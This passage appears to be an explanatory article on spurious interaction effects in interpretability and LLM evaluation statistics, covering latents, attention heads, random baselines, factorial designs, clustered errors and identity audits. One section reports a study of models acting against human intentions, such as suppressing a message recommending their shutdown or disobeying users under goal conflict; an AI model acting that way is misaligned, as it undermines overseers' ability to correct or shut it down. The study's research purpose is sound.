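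The interactions also depend on the choice of coordinates. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with rotated versions that had the same total and spanned the same part of the activation space. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, main effects left a median of 2.2% of the variance unexplained with the original latents and 12% with the rotated directions. The original latents did better in all 18 comparisons, so they are a sensible choice of regressors, but an interaction between two of them still depends on the dictionary they come from.

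The size of the interaction also depends on the strength of the intervention. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, main effects explained more of the variance in eight of nine settings. This is expected of a smooth function, because halving two small changes halves their main effects but reduces their interaction to about a quarter.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also used their tree-based method, ProxySPEX, to study attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups, each with 96 heads and therefore 4,560 pairs. For each of 5,000 random subsets of a group, they set the outputs of the group's remaining heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

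Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this could come from the masking. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues divided the layer's remaining output by the share of heads they had kept, so a head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer remained. If everything after this step were linear, the rescaling alone would create within-layer interactions with about 3% as much variance as the main effects. Since they rescaled all three groups in the same way, the rescaling alone does not explain the increase with depth.

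Whether attention heads interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Heads whose effects on the model's scores are additive can still interact when the outcome is accuracy, because the model's answer changes only when another option's score becomes the highest.

The team then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep. They compared the pruned models with those chosen by a main-effects lasso and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy on the 111 remaining questions at every level of pruning and in every group of layers. All the comparisons use the same questions, and an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so small differences are weak evidence. The consistent ranking suggests that interactions help in choosing heads, but it does not estimate how many of the fitted interactions are false.

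### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing:

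- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, can still look plausible.
- Probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from activations, can still be accurate.
- Sparse autoencoders still find latents that seem interpretable.
- Searches for circuits, the sets of components and connections that supposedly produce a behaviour, still find explanations.
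- Causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm, can also succeed.

The paper proposes running the same method on $B$ randomised networks and comparing the results. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Comparing probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 random versions of it changed the conclusions. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words themselves. Part-of-speech probes beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of named places clearly beat the random baseline by the final layers.

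To test interactions this way, the researcher would repeat her whole search on each random network and record the largest interaction. If she uses a sparse autoencoder, she would train a new one each time. A latent in one network has no counterpart in another, so she could not compare individual pairs across networks. Comparing the largest interactions avoids this problem and, as with shuffled data, accounts for the number of pairs. Nineteen random networks are enough to reach the 5% level.

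Randomising the weights removes main effects along with interactions, as shuffling the response does. A randomised Llama would score close to 25% on four-option questions whichever heads were removed, so its interactions would be small. In the trained model, two heads that both matter could easily show a larger interaction just because accuracy is not additive. Rotating the latents of a trained network, as Ma and colleagues did, is a better comparison because it leaves the rest of the network intact. However, it tests whether latents interact less than arbitrary directions do, and cannot identify which particular interactions are false.

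A random baseline also cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy a 0/1 input. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping A, B or both reproduces the network's behaviour. The output is $A + B - AB$, so the redundancy appears as the interaction term $-AB$. When the input is 1, removing either component alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output to 0, so a search that removes one component at a time would miss both.

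The paper itself calls passing such a test "a low bar".

### Choices left unreported

Researchers searching for circuits make many of the same choices as those searching for interactions among activations, including which prompts to use, what to replace a removed component with, how to measure the output and where to set the cutoff. The evidence on how much these choices matter comes from circuits, so it is only indirect for interactions.

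In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated circuit searches on 100 random resamples of the data, for three tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Changing the settings could lower the overlap even further. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one defensible combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.09. They recommend reporting the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

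In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices together, took every option from published software, and registered the plan in advance. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit, and fixed rules turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and the layers responsible. Two analyses gave different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of analyses, was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the next, from 28%, was that late layers were. The median overlap between circuits was 4%.

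Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the claims, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Claims from real searches were more stable than those from random circuits of the same size, but they looked less stable overall because large random circuits touch every component and always give the same claim. A random baseline for interactions should likewise match the number of terms selected. The study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not hold for others.

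Corrections for multiple testing do not address this kind of variation. Suppose no pair of heads interacts, and a researcher tries 20 versions of her analysis, each with a familywise error rate of 5%. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one produces a false positive would be 64%. The chance is lower when the versions share data, but usually still above 5%. If she reports only a version with a positive result, a Bonferroni correction for its 4,560 pairs does not account for the other 19 versions. The full correction would cover 91,200 tests, and readers cannot apply it unless they know about the other versions.

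A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the analysis in advance or by reporting every version, as Mahale did. A researcher who has already explored several versions can choose one and test its shortlist on new prompts. This controls the error rate for the quantity that version measures. Two heads may interact when their outputs are replaced with zero but not when they are replaced with their averages, and both results can be correct.

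## Interactions among evaluation factors

An evaluator can usually set the conditions she wants to compare, such as a prompt's wording and language or whether the model has a persona or a tool, and choose which combinations to run. Assigning these factors independently of one another and of the questions removes the problem of unrecorded variables, but omitting some combinations or reusing questions many times can still produce false interactions.

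### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors' levels. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) crossed two prompt languages with two answer languages and found an interaction of 301 words, more than 25 standard errors from zero. Norwegian answers were 224 words shorter than English ones when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words longer when it was in Norwegian. If the two factors are coded as −1 and 1, their product is 1 exactly when the answer is in the prompt's language, so the interaction means that matching answers are about 150 words longer on average than non-matching ones.

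Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used three factors with three levels each. They varied the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency of the request. Five OpenAI models attempted the same 164 programming problems under all 27 conditions. For each combination of a format, a persona and an urgency level, the paper measures the interaction as

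$$I = Y_{fpu} - Y_f - Y_p - Y_u + 2Y_0$$

where $Y_{fpu}$ is the pass rate with all three constraints, $Y_f$, $Y_p$ and $Y_u$ are the rates with one constraint each, and $Y_0$ is the rate with none. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the constraints together lowered the pass rate by 3 to 12 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The GPT-4.1 models resisted this effect.

Jadhav and colleagues call $I$ a three-way interaction, but it also includes all three two-way interactions. If JSON and the expert persona interact and urgency has no effect, $I$ is still nonzero.

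The baseline $Y_0$ also counts twice in each interaction, and all eight combinations for a model share it. If a model by chance fails three more problems than usual in the baseline condition, all eight interactions fall by 3.7 points. A consistent pattern across the eight is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

To test significance, Jadhav and colleagues compared pairs of conditions with McNemar's test, which counts the problems that a model solves in one condition but not the other. The test shows whether adding constraints lowers the pass rate, which can happen without an interaction if the effects simply add. A direct test of the interaction would compute $I$ for each problem and check whether its average differs from zero. The study has 40 such interactions, so with a Bonferroni correction the average must be at least 3.23 standard errors from zero to be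 significant. An interaction of 3 points corresponds to five problems and can be at most about 2.3 standard errors from zero. The largest interaction, 12.2 points, could reach the threshold if $I$ were nonzero for no more than a quarter of the problems and always 1 or −1 for those problems.

Prompt length is a separate problem because each constraint adds text. If performance falls faster as prompts grow longer, any two additions will interact, even in a balanced experiment. Padding the shorter prompts with irrelevant text would show whether length is responsible.

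### Two interactions in one column

The number of conditions doubles with each new two-level factor, so evaluators often run only a fraction of them. Suppose an evaluator varies four such factors (wording, language, persona and tool access) and runs eight of the 16 combinations by setting tool access equal to the product of the other three.

| Run | Wording | Language | Persona | Tools | Wording × language | Persona × tools | Refusals |
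|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + | 10% |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − | 10% |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − | 10% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + | 10% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + | 34% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − | 10% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − | 10% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 34% |

The model refuses 34% of the time when it has both the persona and the tools, and 10% of the time otherwise. But the columns for wording × language and persona × tools are identical, so a regression can estimate only the sum of their coefficients, here 6 percentage points. Statisticians call such terms aliased. An evaluator who includes only wording × language will report an interaction that does not exist. Neither more runs per condition nor any correction for multiple testing would fix this.

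Persona and tools each have a main effect of 6 points, while wording and language have none. Under the hierarchy principle, which assumes that interactions usually occur between factors with main effects, persona × tools is a more plausible source than wording × language. This reasoning fails if the factors in the real interaction have no main effects.

Running the other eight combinations separates the two coefficients. In that half, persona × tools is the negative of wording × language, so the shared column gives the wording × language coefficient minus the persona × tools coefficient. The first half gives a sum of 6 and the second a difference of −6, so the wording × language coefficient is 0 and the persona × tools coefficient is 6.

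An evaluator can also choose a fraction in which no two pairwise interactions share a column. With five two-level factors, she can do this with 16 of the 32 combinations by setting the fifth factor to the product of the other four. Each of the ten pairwise interactions still shares its column with a three-way interaction.

Smaller fractions mainly suit the study of main effects. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components, such as a role or a request to check the answer, using three in each prompt. It ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts, each on the same 200 mathematics problems. Since each prompt contains three pairs of components, 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 pairs. At least 42 pairs never appear in any prompt, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about their interactions.

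The order of the runs matters too, because a provider may update a model during an experiment. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) sent prompts to a DeepSeek model in eight batches, each containing every prompt being compared, so that a change between batches would affect all the prompts equally.

### Repeated items

Evaluators usually run each question, or item, several times. Runs of the same item tend to agree because some items are harder than others. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced many evaluators to clustered standard errors, which account for this agreement. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, Miller's work shows that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

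Suppose an evaluation has 100 items with 20 runs each, and two runs of the same item have a correlation of 0.3. The evaluator wants to know whether an item's topic interacts with its format, such as multiple choice. Both are fixed properties of an item. Compared with treating all 2,000 runs as independent, the variance of her estimate is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.3 = 6.7$$

Her standard error should therefore be 2.6 times as large. With the uncorrected standard error, a test at the nominal 5% level rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96/2.6 ≈ 0.75 true standard errors from zero, which happens about 45% of the time when no interaction exists.

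Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this. Ten item-level features form 45 pairs, and each null pair would pass the Bonferroni threshold about 21% of the time, so she should expect about nine false interactions. Adding more runs per item makes the problem worse. Going from 20 to 200 runs reduces the true variance by only 9%, but the naive estimate of the variance falls by 90%, and the error rate of the naive analysis rises to 80%.

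When a factor varies within items, ignoring differences between items can make a test too conservative. If the evaluator runs every item ten times with a persona and ten times without, an item's difficulty affects both conditions and cancels in the comparison. If the persona also has the same effect on every item, the true variance is only 0.7 times the naive estimate, and the nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 2% of the time. The Norwegian study argues that ignoring differences between questions would overstate the interaction's significance, but both languages appear to vary within questions, in which case ignoring those differences would understate it.

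False interactions become a risk again when the persona's effect differs between items and the evaluator tests whether it depends on topic. Suppose that, within a topic, item difficulty accounts for 30% of the variance, differences in the persona's effect for 10%, and noise between runs for 60%. An analysis that ignores items finds a false interaction about 22% of the time. One that allows for difficulty but assumes a constant persona effect does so about 31% of the time, because it removes the variation in difficulty from the standard error without adding the variation in the persona's effect. A simple valid analysis computes the persona's effect on each item, then compares the topics with a t-test that treats each item as one observation.

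The models being evaluated can also be clusters. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of implied meaning, tested four models from Chinese developers and four from American ones. It found an interaction between a model's origin and the language of the test, with a coefficient of 0.50 in log-odds. The coefficient stayed between 0.38 and 0.61 when each model was left out in turn, so no single model explains it. But the result is modest evidence for a claim about developers in general, because origin varies only between models and three of the eight belong to the Qwen3 family. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so even a perfect separation would give a two-sided permutation p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

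### The mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effects and the differences between items together. For run $r$ of item $i$, let $x_{ir}$ be the persona, coded as −½ or ½, and let $t_i$ be the item's topic. If $Y_{ir} = 1$ means a refusal, the model is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y_{ir}=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ir} + \beta_2 t_i + \gamma x_{ir}t_i + u_i + v_i x_{ir}$$

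The logit is the log-odds, and $\gamma$ is the interaction on that scale. The item effect $u_i$ accounts for some items producing more refusals than others, and the item-specific slope $v_i$ lets the persona's effect vary from item to item. The model treats both as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates their variances and correlation. If the evaluator instead tests an interaction between two factors that both vary within items, such as persona and tools, she also needs an item-specific slope on their product.

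These terms matter when her conclusion extends to similar items beyond the 100 she used. If it covers only those 100, she can treat each item's effects as fixed, and the remaining uncertainty comes from noise between runs.

Leaving out slopes can also hide real effects. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) asked language models for moral verdicts on stories, varying the language of the story and the language of the model's reasoning. Its regression gave each model its own intercept but not its own slopes. The interaction between the two languages was close to zero in both datasets, as was the average effect of story language. Yet story language made some models more lenient and others harsher, so the effects cancelled in the average, and an interaction could be hidden in the same way.

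*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a Bayesian framework for models of this kind, designed for evaluations with nested structure. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with resampling whole clusters. On an agentic benchmark, where AI models carry out tasks over many steps, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

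### Twelve factors and unsanctioned behaviour

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used HiBayES to study what leads language models to act against human intentions, for example by suppressing a message that recommends shutting them down. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. For each sample, they independently drew random values for 12 factors, including whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of humans and whether the action would achieve anything. This avoids exact aliasing without requiring every combination of values.

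Their logistic regressions contain only main effects. The 12 factors form 66 pairs, which would need 734 interaction columns because some factors have up to eight values. In an exploratory analysis, the team tested whether an action's effectiveness mattered more when the model had a stated goal, when nobody was overseeing it, or under particular reasoning instructions. None of these interactions was significant. The team did not pursue interactions further because they expected them to be smaller than main effects, harder to estimate, and likely to average out across models and environments.

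The design made the interaction between having a goal and the action being effective harder to estimate. To see more of the behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues gave models a goal in 89% of samples and made the action effective in 85%, so only 1.65% of samples had neither. If the noise is similar in every condition, estimating the interaction to a given precision takes five times as many samples with this design as with even splits.

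There is also some evidence that the main-effects model misses a lot. For a few combinations of model and environment, the team ran configurations 30 times each to estimate how well any function of the configuration could predict behaviour. Even with extra environment-specific factors, the regressions explained on average only about half of what the configuration could explain. Interactions may account for part of the rest, although the estimates were noisy and in one case the team attributed the gap to the choice of transcripts, which the regression did not model.

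The clearest interaction in the study is between a factor and an environment. Goal conflict affected recent Claude models especially strongly in a scenario about buying computer chips, where they almost never disobeyed the user without such a conflict. When the team excluded that scenario and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable models. The team's pooled regressions assume that a factor has the same effect in every environment, so the error bars do not include this variation. The team describes a better statistical model, in which sensitivity to each factor can vary by environment, but says it would need many more environments. The 11 environments in the study come from only six base scenarios, and six is the more relevant sample size for predicting a factor's effect in a new scenario.

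### Audits of combined identities

Auditors often ask whether a model treats people with two marginalised identities differently from what the separate effects of each identity would predict, but many of their comparisons do not test this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names suggesting six combinations of race and gender to a résumé without a name. One model penalised all six groups when the résumé was underqualified, and five of the differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The correction limits false claims that a group differs from the nameless résumé, but a penalty for having any name would produce the same pattern even if race and gender did not interact.

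*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines another common criterion, which flags a combination of identities when it lies further from a reference point than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, Muslim women lie 5 points from the reference, so the criterion flags them even though there is no interaction. In 150 synthetic datasets with main effects but no interactions, the criterion flagged an average of 66 of 738 pairs. A permutation test did not prevent these false discoveries, because shuffling identities among the personas removed the main effects too.

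Rahul and colleagues instead fit an additive regression to all six identity attributes and measure how far each pair's average lies from the regression's prediction. Their test resembles residual shuffling, but it randomly flips the signs of the residuals instead of reordering them. They take the largest standardised distance from each artificial dataset (2,000 in the main analysis) and use these maxima to set the threshold for a familywise error rate of 5%. On continuous synthetic answers, this method flagged 0.09 false pairs per dataset on average.

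Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding creates interactions in the recorded answers that are absent from the hidden scores behind them. This is another effect of scale. If a hidden score of 2.2 rounds to 2, and two identities each add 0.2, either one alone still gives 2 but both together give 3. On rounded synthetic data, the method flagged at least one false pair in 20% of datasets, or in 40% if the detectable interactions created by rounding also count as false.

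In the main experiment, 13 open models answered 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 fictional Indian people. On scores for nine traits, the method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs per model. The most consistent pairs involved gender identity and sexual orientation. For example, all 13 models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted than the separate effects of the two labels predicted. About half of all flagged pairs passed again in a fresh sample.

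The descriptions used 50 templates, which act as repeated items. Ignoring template effects raised the familywise error rate to as much as 23.5% for one model, while including them in the regression brought it back close to 5%. When the prompts were reworded, the main pairs still interacted in most models, but the direction of the interaction often changed, so an auditor should not conclude from one wording that two identities compound or offset each other.

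For combinations too rare in the main data, Rahul and colleagues wrote four versions of each description, changing only two labels. With this within-item design, they found an interaction between caste and class that the main analysis had missed in 12 of the 13 models.

### Partial pooling and FDR control

Partial pooling treats the interactions as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one with mean zero and a standard deviation $\tau$ estimated from the data. An estimate $\hat\gamma$ with standard error $s$ then becomes

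$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\hat\gamma$$

If the estimates vary no more than chance would explain, $\tau$ is close to zero and the model shrinks them all almost to zero. If the distribution is right, the shrunken estimates have the smallest possible average squared error. The model also gives a probability for each interaction. When a 95% interval excludes zero, the probability that the sign is wrong is below 2.5%. An FDR guarantee does not apply to individual interactions, but it holds whatever distribution the real ones follow.

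The difference matters when most interactions are zero and a few are large. The table assumes that the 738 estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, and that every real interaction is five standard errors in size. Pooling selects an interaction when its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Real interactions | Method | Cutoff in standard errors | Real ones found | False ones selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
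| 5 | Partial pooling | 5.15 | 2.2 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 40 | Partial pooling | 2.6 | 39.7 | 6.8 |
| 40 | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 2.75 | 39.5 | 4.1 |

With five real interactions, pooling misses more than half of them because the 733 zeros make $\tau$ small. With 40 real interactions, about 15% of pooling's selections are false, although the model implies that fewer than 2.5% have the wrong sign. A distribution that allows many exact zeros would fit better. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the share of false selections just below 10% in both cases.

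Rahul and colleagues tested MAIHDA, a pooling method that epidemiologists use to compare combined social identities. It flagged at least one false pair in 97% of 30 rounded datasets without planted interactions. When they planted large interactions, MAIHDA found 76% of them, but only 28% of its selections were correct, compared with 72% for their own method. MAIHDA does not guarantee a familywise error rate, so the 97% figure does not show that it failed at its purpose, but its low precision is a practical problem for anyone who uses it to produce a list of interactions. FDR control did not automatically do better. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to regressions with ordinary standard errors found more planted interactions than Bonferroni but with much lower precision, because the p-values were wrong.

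An evaluator can select interactions with an FDR procedure and report pooled estimates of their sizes, which corrects some of the exaggeration that selection causes. But both methods depend on accurate standard errors. In the earlier example with 20 runs per item, the naive standard errors were 2.6 times too small. If no interaction between item-level factors were real, an evaluator using pooling would mistake the extra variation for real differences and select about 41% of the candidates, while one using Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would select about 44%.
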